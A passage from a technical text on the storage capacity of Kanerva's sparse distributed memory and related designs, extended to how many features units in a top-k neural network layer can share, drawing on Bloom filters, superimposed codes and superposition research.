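where i is the number of bits per connection. For 1,000 units and a coding level of 1%, the limiting values of i give about 12 patterns per unit under the Amit–Fusi rule and 108 under the covariance rule. Dubreuil and colleagues' forgetting net of 10,000 units also has about 12. In the worked example with three-way connections, each unit takes part in about 22,000. If each unit of a 1,000-unit net belonged to only one ten-unit pattern, the net would hold 100 patterns and use one in a hundred of its two-way connections.

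## Capacity of Kanerva's sparse distributed memory

Pentti Kanerva developed sparse distributed memory in the 1980s as a model of human long-term memory. Unlike a Willshaw net, which receives patterns that are already sparse, it accepts dense patterns and computes a sparse code for them. It compares each input with a large set of fixed random addresses and activates the few units whose addresses are close enough. Its hidden layer therefore works much like a top-k layer, except that the addresses are not learned.

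### One write and one read

An ordinary computer memory has one storage location for every possible address, so 20-bit addresses need about a million locations. Kanerva wanted addresses of around a thousand bits. Two random addresses of that length differ in about half their bits, so a copy with a hundred wrong bits is still far closer to the original than to any unrelated address. But nobody can build a location for each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible addresses. *Sparse Distributed Memory and Related Models* (Kanerva, 1993) describes a design that has locations for only a random sample of them. Kanerva calls these hard locations.

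Let d be the number of bits in an address and n the number of hard locations. Each location has a fixed random d-bit address and one counter for each bit position of the stored words. An input address activates every location whose address differs from it in at most H bits, where H is the Hamming radius. These are a small fraction f of the locations, or about k = fn of them.

To write a word, the memory updates the counters of every active location, adding 1 where the corresponding bit of the word is 1 and subtracting 1 where it is 0. To read, it sums the counters of the active locations column by column and outputs a 1 wherever the total is above zero.

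Suppose a memory has six locations and stores three-bit words. The first word is 101, and its address activates locations 1, 2 and 3, so each of them holds (+1, −1, +1). The second word is 110, and its address activates locations 3, 4 and 5, so location 3 now holds (+2, 0, 0). Reading at the first address adds up locations 1, 2 and 3 to give (4, −2, 2), whose signs give 101. These totals are three copies of the first word plus one copy of the second, because the two addresses share one location. A slightly wrong address that activates locations 2, 3 and 6 gives (3, −1, 1), which is still 101.

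Sparse distributed memory is also a neural network with one hidden layer. Each hard location is a hidden unit, its address is the set of incoming weights, and its counters are the outgoing weights. If we write all the address bits as +1 and −1, the dot product of an input with a location's address is d minus twice the number of bits in which they differ. A unit that switches on when this product is at least d − 2H is therefore active exactly when the input is within Hamming distance H of its address. Adding a word to the counters is a Hebbian rule. Kanerva points out that, unlike in networks trained by gradient descent, the incoming weights stay fixed while the data are being stored, and the hidden layer is much larger than the input. Trained networks of the time usually had fewer hidden units than inputs.

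Ordinary computer memory is the special case in which each of the 2ᵈ addresses has a location, the radius is zero, and each counter holds one bit. Every address then has its own unit.

### The sample memory

Kanerva's standard example has addresses and words of 1,000 bits, a million locations, and 10,000 stored words. A radius of 447 bits activates about 445 locations, so the active fraction f is 0.000445. An active location's address still differs from the input in almost 45% of its bits. Random addresses differ from the input in 500 bits on average, with a standard deviation of about 16, so few fall within 447 bits.

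The memory has a billion counters, each ranging from −15 to 15. Ideally about 368 locations would be active, but the radius has to be a whole number. A radius of 446 activates 354 locations on average and a radius of 447 activates 445, and Kanerva chose 447.

### Signal and noise

As in the six-location example, a read sums the stored words, counting each word once for every location that its address shares with the read address. In *Comparison Between Sparsely Distributed Memory and Hopfield-type Neural Network Models*, Keeler (1986) used this to extend the signal-to-noise argument for Hopfield nets to sparse distributed memory.

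Suppose the memory holds M random words and we read at the exact address of one of them. That word contributes about fn copies, or 445 in the sample memory. Each other word shares f²n locations with it on average, or 0.2, so the 10,000 other words together contribute about 2,000 copies, more than four times as many. But at any one bit position those copies are as likely to be 0 as 1, so they mostly cancel.

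To find how completely they cancel, we need the variance of the total. The number of locations that two addresses share varies approximately as a Poisson variable, whose variance equals its mean, λ = f²n. Multiplied by a random sign, it contributes λ + λ² to the variance. The number of active locations also varies from one address to another, with variance fn. If R is the expected signal divided by the standard deviation of the total, then

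R² = (fn)² / (fn + Mλ(1 + λ)).

Turning this upside down separates the sources of error:

1/R² = 1/(fn) + M/n + Mf².

For the sample memory, the three terms are 0.0022, 0.0100 and 0.0020, which gives R = 8.4. The memory returns a wrong bit when the noise is larger than the signal and has the opposite sign. This happens about once in 1,000 bits at R = 3.1 and practically never at R = 8.4.

### Why an intermediate radius is best

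Only the first and third terms depend on how many locations are active. The first is large when few are active, because the number of copies of the wanted word then varies a lot in proportion to its average. The third is large when many are active, because unrelated words then share several locations at once, and each adds a block of copies that all have the same sign. With a million locations and 10,000 words:

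| Active locations | Words written to each location | R |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 1 | 7.1 |
| 368 | 3.7 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.0 |

Setting the derivative of 1/R² to zero gives the best fraction,

f = (2nM)^(−1/3),

which is 0.000368 here. As the memory fills, the best set of active locations becomes smaller. Kanerva adds that a noisy read address calls for a somewhat larger fraction, though usually less than twice as large.

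Kanerva and Keeler left out the first term in an earlier version of the calculation. In *Capacity for Patterns and Sequences in Kanerva's SDM*, Keeler later checked the approximation against an exact formula for a memory with 150-bit words, 2,000 locations and 100 stored words. Without the first term, R² approaches n/M, or 20, as the radius shrinks, which would make the smallest radius the best. The exact value falls at both small and large radii. Restoring the term removes most of the error, though the approximation can still be inaccurate when unrelated addresses share one or more locations on average.

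The same paper includes a simulation by David Cohn with 128-bit words and 1,024 locations. Cohn wrote between 1 and 501 words and counted how many were recovered without error. For a given number of words, the share recovered peaked at an intermediate radius. The formula implies that, even at the best radius, a memory of this size should return about 80% of its words perfectly when it holds 50, and fewer than 30% when it holds 100.

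### Words per location and bits per connection

For a very large memory at its best radius, the first and third terms vanish, leaving 1/R² = M/n, so the memory holds M = n/R² words. If 99.9% of bits must be right, R² is about 9.5 and the limit is 0.105 words per location. For a million locations, Kanerva gives 0.096, or 96,000 words, which requires narrowing the radius until only about 170 locations are active. With 445 active, the memory can hold about 85,000 words at the same accuracy. He recommends storing far fewer in practice, 1% to 5% as many words as locations, because real read addresses are noisy.

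Word length does not appear in the formula. Doubling the number of locations doubles the number of words the memory can store, even if the words stay the same length. A Hopfield net can't grow this way, because its units are the bits of its patterns. At the same standard of recall, a Hopfield net for 1,000-bit patterns holds about 100 of them.

The sample memory has a billion counters and the Hopfield net has a million connections, so the memory uses about a thousand times the hardware to store about 900 times as many words. Keeler showed that both models store 1/R² bits per connection, apart from a factor close to 1. At one error per thousand bits, this is about 0.10 bits per connection, so storing 10,000 bits takes about 96,000 connections in either model. Keeler's calculation treats each counter as one connection, but a counter that runs from −15 to 15 needs five bits, so the memory stores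 less than 0.10 bits per bit of hardware. *Comparison Between Kanerva's SDM and Hopfield‐type Neural Networks* (1988) extends the result to networks whose connections join more than two units.

If each counter keeps only its sign, which takes one bit, Keeler's figure falls from 0.10 to 0.07 bits per connection, compared with 0.69 for the Willshaw net. The covariance rule loses the same factor of 1.57 when it keeps only signs. The rest of the gap to the Willshaw net comes mainly from the words, which are dense. In a Willshaw net with 10 of 1,000 output units active, storing a pair touches ten connections from each active input unit. In sparse distributed memory, a word changes all 1,000 counters of every location it reaches. Making the hidden layer sparser doesn't help, because the middle term, M/n, does not contain f.

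### What "exponential capacity" takes

Capacity can't keep growing in proportion to the number of locations, because there are only 2ᵈ addresses of d bits and adding locations must eventually stop helping. Chou made this correction in *The Capacity of the Kanerva Associative Memory Is Exponential* and worked out the limit for memories that must tolerate errors in the address.

A memory has a radius of attraction δ if it returns a stored word exactly from every address that differs from the word's own address in at most a fraction δ of its bits. Each word then claims all the addresses in a sphere around its own. The sphere contains about 2^(d·h₂(δ)) addresses, where

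h₂(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ).

Dividing the 2ᵈ addresses among spheres of this size leaves room for about

2^(d(1 − h₂(δ)))

different words. No associative memory of this kind can do better, however it works inside. Chou proved that sparse distributed memory reaches this rate of growth if its radius and number of locations are right.

The best access radius, as a fraction ρ = H/d of the address length, is

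ρ = ½ − √(¼ − ¾δ(1 − ⅔δ)),

and the number of locations must grow as 2^(κd), where

κ = 2h₂(ρ) − 2δ − 2(1 − δ)·h₂((ρ − δ/2)/(1 − δ)) + 1 − h₂(δ).

The third term comes from counting the locations that a stored address and a faulty copy of it both activate, which have to outweigh the noise. Evaluating the formulas gives:

| Radius of attraction δ | Best access radius ρ | Words stored | Locations needed | Words per location, r |
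|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2ᵈ | 2ᵈ | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.076 | 2^(0.53d) | 2^(0.77d) | 2^(−0.08d) |
| 0.2 | 0.154 | 2^(0.28d) | 2^(0.55d) | 2^(−0.10d) |

The number of words the memory can store grows exponentially with address length, but so does the number of locations, which must exceed the number of words if the memory has to correct any errors. With 100-bit addresses and δ = 0.1, the rates imply about 13 million locations for each stored word. This is only a rough figure, because Chou does not determine factors that grow more slowly than exponentially and warns that the upper bound has no meaning for a fixed address length. The sample memory has 1,000-bit addresses and a million locations, or about 2²⁰, so its κ is 0.02, which is in the range where the number of words is roughly proportional to the number of locations.

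The last column is the number of words multiplied by the fraction of locations that each word activates. At these settings, an average location holds far less than one word. The memory achieves its exponential capacity with almost no unit reuse because it has so many locations that most stay empty.

### How many words share a location

In the practical range, locations do share words. Unit reuse is again r = kM/n = fM, which is 0.000445 × 10,000 ≈ 4.5 for the sample memory. The number of words per location varies by chance, with about 94% of locations holding two or more, 5% holding one and 1% holding none. At the limit of 96,000 words, with about 170 locations active, each location holds about 17 words on average.

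M is at most n/R², so r is at most k/R². When 99.9% of bits must be right, each location can hold at most about one word for every ten active locations. With 1,000 units and exactly ten active, that limit is about one word per unit, compared with 69 patterns per unit in the Willshaw net. So even for random codes, the number of items each unit serves depends on what the outgoing connections have to produce as well as on the layer's coding level.

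Each location's address is random and fixed before any data arrive, so no rule decides which words share a location. Suppose two words share a location whose address differs from each of them in 447 of 1,000 bits. The two words then differ from each other in about 2 × 0.447 × 0.553, or 49.4%, of their bits. That is 494 bits, against 500 for two words picked at random. Words that share a location are therefore barely more alike than any others, and no common property of the inputs explains when the location switches on.

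Giving each word its own locations would take 445 locations per word, so a million locations could hold about 2,200 words. Random addresses would not divide the inputs that way, so the designer would need to know the data in advance, as in McClelland's net with one hidden unit per pair.

### Locations that read only a few bits

A hard location in the original design compares all 1,000 bits of its address with the input. Jaeckel (1989), in *An Alternative Design for a Sparse Distributed Memory*, instead gives each location ten randomly selected coordinates and a required value for each. The location is active if all ten bits match, whatever the other 990 are. This happens with probability 1/2¹⁰, so about 977 of a million locations are active.

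Kanerva's design, here with a radius of 451, also activates about one location in a thousand, but the designs differ in how quickly the set of active locations changes as the address changes.

| Bits in which two addresses differ | Shared locations, Kanerva's design | Shared locations, ten coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 977 |
| 50 | 445 | 583 |
| 100 | 267 | 339 |
| 200 | 97 | 104 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.91 |

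In Kanerva's design, an error in 5% of the address bits changes more than half of the active locations. The ten-coordinate design loses fewer, because a location drops out only if at least one of its ten bits is wrong. Jaeckel calculated how many words each design can store if the read address has 100 wrong bits and each bit of the word must come back correctly 99% of the time. Kanerva's design holds 6,433 words and the ten-coordinate design holds 11,972. With a perfect read address, the same method gives about 92,000 words for Kanerva's design, so the 100 wrong bits reduce its capacity by more than nine-tenths.

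Jaeckel's hyperplane design, from *A Class of Designs for a Sparse Distributed Memory* (1989), is a variant for sparse addresses, which have 100 of 1,000 bits on. Two unrelated addresses of this kind share about ten active bits and differ in about 180, so the original design treats them as similar. They then share about 119 locations instead of one, and the noise overwhelms the signal. In the hyperplane design, a location is active if three particular address bits are all on. Each address activates about 973 of a million locations, and two unrelated addresses share fewer than one on average.

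For comparison, Jaeckel adapted Kanerva's design by giving the hard locations sparse addresses and activating those that share at least 20 active bits with the input. If the read address has 80 of the 100 correct bits on, the adapted design holds about 6,700 words and the hyperplane design about 35,900. A unit that detects a conjunction of three active inputs therefore separates sparse codes much better than one that compares all the inputs. Kanerva notes that the granule cells of the cerebellum, which have three to five inputs each, resemble the units of such a design more than those of his own.

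### Fixing the number of active locations

A fixed radius activates a different number of locations for each input. Keeler considered a variant that always selects the same number, which is a top-k rule applied to the closeness of each location's address to the input. The signal is then always exactly k copies, so the first source of error disappears and leaves

1/R² = M/n + Mf².

This formula favours the smallest possible k, but it is unreliable there because it assumes that the noise is the sum of many small contributions. With k = 1, a million locations and 10,000 words, it predicts practically no errors, yet about 1% of the words would share their only location with another word. Where the two words disagree, the counter would be at zero and the output would be 0, so a quarter of each word's bits would be wrong on average. With only one location per word, the word also could not be recovered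 when a noisy address selects a different location. Several active locations are therefore still necessary, although the formula no longer gives a reason for them.

Fixing k matters more for real data, which come in clusters. With a fixed radius, an input in a region with many hard locations activates too many of them, and an input in an empty region may activate none. Fixing k in effect adjusts the radius for each input, and Keeler recommends it for correlated patterns. David Marr's 1969 model of the cerebellum had already done something similar. As Kanerva describes it, 7,000 input fibres feed 200,000 cells, and inhibition adjusts the cells' firing threshold so that between 500 and 5,000 cells are active however many inputs are on.

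### When the addresses are learned

Clustered data can still cause problems when k is fixed. If the hard locations are spread evenly over the address space but the inputs occupy only a small part of it, the inputs keep activating the same locations. Those locations store so many words that their counters hold mostly noise, while the rest stay empty.

The simplest solution is to put the hard locations where the data are. Kanerva reports several experiments that did this. Joglekar stored data for converting English text into speech sounds and got the best results when he used some of the data's own addresses as the hard addresses. In Danforth's experiment, recognition of spoken digits improved dramatically when addresses taken from spoken words replaced random ones, but a design in which each location read three selected coordinates did better still.

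Gradient descent can also adjust every incoming weight during training. Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023) turned the memory into a network trained this way in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, with a top-k rule that they justify using Keeler's argument. Only the k most active units learn from an input, so each moves towards the inputs that activate it and becomes specialised. Units that start too far from the data may never be among the top k and so never learn. To avoid these "dead" neurons, Bricken and colleagues begin training with all units active and lower k gradually, so that every unit moves close to the data before the competition starts.

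Learning changes which items share a unit, but the average number of items per unit stays at kM/n, or rises above this among the working units if others are dead. In the random design, words that share a unit have addresses almost as different as those of two words chosen at random. A unit that moves towards the inputs that activate it instead collects inputs that resemble one another, so it can come to represent one feature, like the "red" unit in Olah's example.

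## Predicting unit reuse when several features share a top-k layer

In the memories described so far, the units that are on at any moment all belong to one pattern. A layer in a trained network usually has to represent several things at once. If a photograph shows a dog on a red carpet, the same k active units must represent the snout, the colour and the carpet. The calculation of unit reuse must therefore include s, the number of features present.

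### Dividing k active units among s features

Suppose each feature has a code of c units, s features are present, and the layer switches on all their codes. If the codes don't overlap, sc units come on, so the layer can show all s features only if

sc ≤ k.

With 64 of 1,024 units active and four units per feature, sixteen features can be active at once without sharing units. If each feature's four units are chosen at random, a few will overlap, and sixteen features will cover about 62 different units on average.

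A reader decides whether a feature is present by checking whether all c of its units are on. This test never misses a feature whose code is complete, but it can produce a false reading. If an absent feature has a random code, its first unit is on with probability k/n, its second with probability (k − 1)/(n − 1), and so on. The chance that all c are on is therefore about (k/n)^c. Nearly all of the F features are absent from any one input, so the expected number of false readings is F(k/n)^c. Allowing one per input, which is the same standard as one spurious unit per recall in the Willshaw net, gives

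F ≈ (n/k)^c and r = Fc/n ≈ (c/n)(n/k)^c.

The second formula is the predicted reuse when the layer holds as many features as the standard allows. For 64 of 1,024 units:

| Units per feature, c | Features that fit at once | Features in total, F | Features per unit, r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dedicated) | 64 | 1,024 | 1 |
| 2 (random) | 32 | 256 | 0.5 |
| 3 (random) | 21 | 4,096 | 12 |
| 4 (random) | 16 | 65,536 | 256 |
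| 5 (random) | 12 | 1,048,576 | 5,120 |

The approximation slightly overestimates how often false readings occur. For c = 4, multiplying the exact fractions gives one false reading in 71,700 tries instead of one in 65,536.

Random codes of two units are worse than dedicated units. They hold only a quarter as many features and show half as many at once. Shared codes hold more features than dedicated units only when (n/k)^c exceeds n, which means

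c > ln n / ln(n/k).

Here the break-even code size is 2.5 units, so each code needs at least three. When s features are present, the code size c can be at most k/s, so shared codes do better only if s is below k · ln(n/k) / ln n, or about 25.

The threshold is lower in sparser layers. With 10 of 1,000 units active, it is 1.5, and two-unit codes hold 10,000 features, with five active at a time. The small language model of Korznikov and colleagues keeps 8 of 8,192 units active, so its threshold is 1.3. By the formula, two-unit codes in that layer could hold about a million features, with four active at a time and 256 features on each unit.

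The break-even point also depends on how many false readings are allowed. If only one input in a hundred may contain one, F falls a hundredfold, and four-unit codes in the 64-of-1,024 layer hold 655 features, fewer than the 1,024 that dedicated units hold. The break-even point rises to 4.2 units per code. Five-unit codes hold about 10,500 features, and twelve of these can be present together.

Better codes than random ones could hold more features, up to a limit set by the number of states. The layer has about 2³⁴¹ states with 64 units on, and every possible set of sixteen features needs a different one, so the layer can hold at most about 18 million features, whatever the codes and the method of reading them. Random four-unit codes reach less than one percent of that number, but they let a reader test each feature separately by looking at four units.

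### The same calculation in a Bloom filter

Computer scientists use this arithmetic for a data structure called the Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom introduced in 1970. *Network Applications of Bloom Filters* (Broder and Mitzenmacher, 2004) describes it as an array of bits that represents a set. Several hash functions, which are fixed rules, each map an item to a seemingly random position in the array. To add an item to the set, the filter sets the bits at its positions to 1. To test whether an item is in the set, we check that all the bits at its positions are 1. Early UNIX spell-checkers stored their dictionaries this way, so they never rejected a word that was in the dictionary but occasionally accepted a misspelling.

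The bits of the filter correspond to the units of the layer, the stored items to the features present, and an item's positions to a feature code. In the notation used here, the chance of a false reading is

(1 − e^(−sc/n))^c,

where the expression in brackets is the fraction of bits that are on. Using more positions per item makes each test stricter but fills the array faster. The best compromise is c = (n/s) ln 2, which leaves half the bits on, as in the Willshaw net at its best load.

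A top-k layer can't get near this optimum because it caps the number of active units. With sixteen features present, an uncapped layer of 1,024 units would do best with about 44 units per feature, and an absent feature would look present about once in 18 trillion tries. With a cap of 64 active units, each feature gets four units, and an absent feature looks present once in 65,536 tries.

The cap is less of a handicap if we count information instead of units. Broder and Mitzenmacher cite Mitzenmacher's work on filters that one computer compresses before sending to another. An ordinary filter with 16 bits per item and eleven hash functions has an error rate of 0.046%. A filter with 48 bits per item and three hash functions has an error rate of 0.022%, and it compresses to fewer than 16 bits per item. About 6% of its bits are on, so it closely resembles a 64-of-1,024 layer representing 21 features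 with three units each. Such a layer needs many units in total for each feature, but each unit is off so often that it carries little information.

Bloom's original formula is only approximate. *On the False-Positive Rate of Bloom Filters* (Bose, Guo and colleagues, 2007) showed that his analysis was incorrect and gave a corrected one. The number of on bits varies from one filter to the next, and an overfull filter adds more errors than an equally underfull one avoids. A layer with exactly k active units does not have this variation.

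### Guaranteeing that no feature is misread

The formula gives an average, but in a particular layer some combinations of features will produce false readings every time they occur. Kautz and Singleton (1964), in *Nonrandom Binary Superimposed Codes*, asked what it takes to rule out such combinations.

Their problem came from libraries. A librarian described each document by 5 to 15 terms from a dictionary of perhaps 1,000 to 10,000, and recorded the terms as notches along the edge of a card. Each term had a few notch positions, typically three or four chosen at random, and a card carried the notches for all its terms. To search for a term, the librarian raised small bars under its positions, which lifted every card except those with notches in all of them. Sometimes an unwanted card also stayed down, because its other terms happened to supply the right notches. Librarians called this a "false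 drop", and it is the same as a false reading. The numbers are close to those of the worked example, with thousands of features, about ten present at once, and three or four positions each.

Kautz and Singleton call a set of codes "zero-false-drop of order m" if no combination of up to m codes ever covers another code completely. One way to ensure this is to limit overlap. If any two codes share at most t units, then m codes together can cover at most mt units of any other code, so it is enough that

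c > mt.

They give an example with nine units, which we can arrange in a square:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 |

Suppose nine units are numbered row by row in a 3×3 grid, and each feature uses three of them. Three features use the rows, three use the columns, and six use sets with one unit in each row and each column, such as {1,5,9} and {1,6,8}. Each unit belongs to four of these twelve features, and any two features share at most one unit. When two features are present, an absent feature therefore has at most two of its three units on. For example, if {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} are present, unit 7 of {1,4,7} is off. So nine units can hold twelve features and show any two of them without error, while dedicated units could hold only nine features. Three present features can cause errors. If {7,8,9} is also present, all nine units are on and all twelve features look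 present.

For a larger layer, Kautz and Singleton use a block construction like the one already described, with two free symbols and a formula that computes the rest. Eight blocks of 128 units give 16,384 codes of eight units, any two of which share at most one unit. Seven features can then be present at once with no possibility of a false reading, and they use at most 56 of the 64 active units. The other eight must be zero, as they would be if a ReLU removed them, because a single stray unit could complete a code. Each unit serves 128 features. Random codes of eight units would hold about 4.3 billion features at one false reading per input, so the guarantee reduces the number of features by a factor of about 260,000.

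With k = 64, this guarantee can't hold for more than seven features present at once unless the layer has at least as many units as features. Kautz and Singleton proved that if a code has no more units than the number of features present, at least one of its units must belong to no other code. Otherwise, every unit would be shared with some other feature, and those features together would cover the code. If sixteen features with four units each are to be present without any risk of error, every feature needs a private unit, so 65,536 features need at least 65,536 units. A layer that accepts one false reading per input needs 1,024. Keeping the guarantee with more features than units requires c to be larger than s, so s(s + 1) can't exceed k, and s can be at most 7 when k = 64.

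The gap remains when the layer can have any number of active units, although it appears only at larger values of s. *On r-Cover-free Families* (Füredi, 1996) proves that, for codes of this kind, log₂ F is at most about (4 log₂ s / s²) · n when s features are active at once and s is large. The number of units needed therefore grows almost as fast as s². A Bloom filter that allows one false reading needs a number of units that grows only in proportion to s, about 1.44 s · log₂ F.

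Instead of checking features one by one, a reader could look for the only combination of features that explains the whole pattern. This adds at most one feature to the worst-case guarantee, because Kautz and Singleton showed that if such a reader can identify every combination of up to m features, checking each feature separately is already safe for up to m − 1. The advantage on typical inputs may be much larger, as the ceiling of 18 million features suggests.

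### Estimating reuse from F and s

The prediction starts with two estimates, the number of features that the layer has to represent and the number present in a typical input.

If F is at most n and s is at most k, each feature can have its own unit, so no unit has to be reused. If F is larger than n, the layer must either leave some features out or put several on the same unit. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) makes this pigeonhole argument and describes a case with far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible combinations of them. Its worked example has 16 active features, 1,024 neurons, 65,536 features and about 5 × 10⁶³ combinations.

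To keep false readings at one per input or fewer, features that share units need codes of at least

c = ln F / ln(n/k)

units, rounded up. We then check whether sc is within k. If it is, the predicted reuse is Fc/n. If it isn't, the layer can't show all the features present, at least not at this standard. The table applies the procedure to a layer with 64 of 1,024 units active.

| Case | Example | What follows | Features per unit |
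|---|---|---|---|
| F ≤ n and s ≤ k | 800 features, 40 present | Dedicated units are enough, and nothing forces reuse | 1 or fewer |
| F > n and sc ≤ k | 10,000 features, 12 present, c = 4 | Features must share units, and codes of several units keep them readable | 39 |
| sc > k | 10,000 features, 30 present, c = 4 | The codes need 120 active units, so the layer drops features | undetermined |

In the third case, the layer could use shorter codes to fit more features in. With two units each, all thirty fit, but about 39 absent features would also look present. The layer could instead give dedicated units to 1,024 of the features and leave the rest unrepresented.

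Which units top-k selection drops depends on the relative strengths of the active features. Suppose twenty features with four units each are active in a layer that keeps only 64 units, so about one unit in five is dropped. If some features are clearly weaker than others, the four weakest disappear and the other sixteen remain intact. If all are about equally strong and the losses fall at random, each feature keeps all four of its units with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%, so only about eight of the twenty remain readable.

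The number of features present also varies between inputs. If features are rare and occur independently, the number follows a Poisson distribution. When the average is sixteen, about 43% of inputs contain more than sixteen features and overfill the layer, compared with about 3% when the average is ten. With four-unit codes, the average therefore has to stay well below k/c.

The table of capacities gave 256 features per unit for four-unit codes only because that layer was full. If the inputs contain 5,000 features worth representing, the same codes give a reuse of 20, and if they contain 800, dedicated units give a reuse below one. Since c grows only as the logarithm of F, the predicted reuse is nearly proportional to F, and overestimating F tenfold makes the reuse at least ten times too high. F must be estimated separately, because the calculation gives only the largest number of features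 that random codes can hold at a given standard. The pigeonhole argument gives the smallest amount of sharing, F/n, once the layer represents more features than it has units.

Features can also share units when there are enough for each feature to have its own. A layer with 800 features could give each one a code of four random units, with a reuse of about 3, which would make it more robust to losing a unit. Dedicated units are therefore possible at low F, but not guaranteed.

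### What lies between possible and predicted

The number of features a layer could hold may differ from the number its units actually serve, because the capacity calculation relies on assumptions that may not hold. Kautz and Singleton criticized the usual analysis of random codes for assuming that librarians use all terms equally often and choose them independently, neither of which is true for real documents. They added that any particular random code is likely to contain a few bad combinations. Among 65,536 random four-unit codes on 1,024 units, about 190 pairs share three of their four units. When one feature of such a pair is present, the other also looks present about one time in seventeen.

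Learned codes may be better or worse than random ones. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, examined 40 released matrices of feature directions, most of them from sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to split a model's activations into features. They measured how much the features interfere when a reader recovers each one with a weighted sum. In every matrix, the interference was 0.6% to 20% higher than for a random code of the same shape. The same training recipe applied to a randomly initialised model gave nearly the random value, which suggests the excess comes from what the model has learned. These matrices describe directions in a dense activation space, not codes in a top-k layer, so the size of the excess doesn't transfer. Still, the results don't support the idea that learned codes usually pack features better than random ones.

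Uneven use of the units matters more. If half of the 1,024 units were never active, the other half would be active twice as often, and the chance of a false reading with four-unit codes would rise sixteenfold. The layer would then hold 4,096 features instead of 65,536, and each working unit would be shared by 32 features instead of 256.

The best code for a feature also depends on its frequency and importance. A shared code causes errors only when features collide, while leaving a feature out causes an error every time it appears. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) calculates the expected error for two features and a single unit, where each feature is present with probability p. If the unit represents only one feature, the expected error is p. If it represents one with positive values and the other with negative values, a ReLU for each feature recovers both values correctly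 unless both features are present, and the expected error is 2p². Sharing the unit therefore gives a lower error only when p is below one half, and at p = 1% the error is fifty times smaller. A top-k layer with a ReLU can't use negative values in this way, but the effect of frequency is similar.

Elhage and colleagues found that in small trained networks, every feature had its own neuron when each was present at least about half the time. When features were present between 20% and 50% of the time, the three most important still had dedicated neurons, while the next three shared two neurons as a binary code. Average reuse can hide this kind of mixed arrangement, since a layer could have hundreds of monosemantic units for common features and put all its rare features on the rest.

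The prediction also assumes that the network gains something by representing more features and that training finds codes that let it do so. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) give some evidence for this in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, where they found shared codes of several neurons in small networks trained on logical formulas. But two training objectives that both reward accurate outputs can lead to very different codes. Borobia and colleagues trained 400 small networks and calculated, for each, how many features could be present before a weighted sum with a constant added was bound to fail for at least one of them. When training minimised squared error, the limit fell to a single feature. When it minimised the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes much more heavily, the limit rose from about 4.5 to 10.5 as the networks grew wider.

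The estimate of s is itself an assumption about the data. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) calls feature sparsity central to the idea of superposition, meaning that only a small subset of features is active in any computation. If a network's features are common, the layer falls into the third case of the table, where it already drops features and sharing units would only add false readings.

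### Graded activations and linear readers

In a real top-k layer the activations are graded, and the next layer reads them with weighted sums instead of checking the c units of a code one by one.

Graded activations can carry more information than binary ones. If two present features share a unit and their contributions add, the unit is more active than usual. The counting Bloom filter described by Broder and Mitzenmacher is similar, replacing each bit with a small counter so that items can be removed. A reader that has identified one feature can subtract its contribution and examine what remains. It can also reject an absent feature whose four units are all on but at very different strengths. A reader that computes only one weighted sum per feature can do neither.

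With binary activations, the reader can check a whole code with one weighted sum, by adding up the four units and responding if the total is above 3.5. With graded activations this test can fail, because three units at a strength of 1.5 total 4.5 even when the fourth is off. The reader then accepts some features with only three of four units on. If it accepted every such feature, the number of false readings among 65,536 features would rise from 1 to about 61. If any two of the four were enough, there would be about 1,400.

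The next layer may also need a numerical value for each feature instead of a yes or no. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) call a feature separable if some weighted sum is always higher when the feature is present than when it is absent. They use a stricter definition, which requires the sum to match the feature's value to within a small error ε on every input, because features that are only separable can be too close together for later layers to combine them.

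The stricter definition reduces the capacity of the block codes. In the design with eight units per feature and seven features present, an absent feature can have seven of its eight units on. Its units then average 7/8, against 1 for a present feature, so the two are only narrowly separable. To keep the average for an absent feature at or below 1/4, we can use sixteen blocks of 64 units, with sixteen units per feature. Four features then fill the 64 active places, and each covers at most one unit of any absent feature's code. The same construction gives 4,096 such codes. Requiring values to within a quarter therefore reduces the layer's capacity from 16,384 features, seven at a time, to 4,096 features, four at a time.

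On average the interference is smaller. Borobia and colleagues give the lowest possible mean squared interference between features that a weighted sum reads from n units, which is

(F − n) / (n(F − 1)),

and they found that random codes reach it almost exactly. With 65,536 features on 1,024 units it is 0.00096, so one present feature typically shifts the reading of another by about 3% of its full strength. Sixteen present features shift it by about 12%. If these shifts followed a normal distribution, a threshold at half strength would produce about two false readings per input, close to the one that four-unit codes give.

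This average barely depends on how many units a feature uses. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) analysed random codes that a network adds together and reads with weighted sums. Sparse codes had the same signal-to-noise ratio as dense ones, because setting many of the elements to zero reduced the signal and the noise equally. The ratio is √(n/s) for s features on n units, which is 8 for sixteen features on 1,024 units.

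The normal distribution, however, describes short codes poorly. The average of four binary units can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1. For about one absent feature in fifty it is 1/2 or more, so a threshold at half strength gives 1,400 false readings rather than two. A linear reader of four-unit codes therefore has to set its threshold close to full strength, where losing a single unit makes it miss a feature that is present.

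## Limits on computing with shared units

The figure of 65,536 features is how many can be told apart on 1,024 units once the right units are on. A hidden layer must also switch on the right units, which means computing new features from those in the layer before, such as "dog" from "snout" and "fur".

The capacity of a hidden layer is harder to bound than that of a memory, because a memory only has to respond correctly to the cues it has stored, while a layer must give the right output for every combination of features that may occur. The layer's output is also the next layer's input, so a wrongly active unit in one layer adds interference to the next, and errors can grow with depth.

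Computation in superposition means computing more features than a layer has units. The published results cover ReLU layers in which each unit has its own fixed threshold, but not top-k layers.

### Half a million ANDs from 1,024 units

The basic operation in this work is the logical AND of two features, which a single unit can compute as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The result is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. Computing the AND of every pair among 1,000 features this way takes 499,500 units, one per pair.

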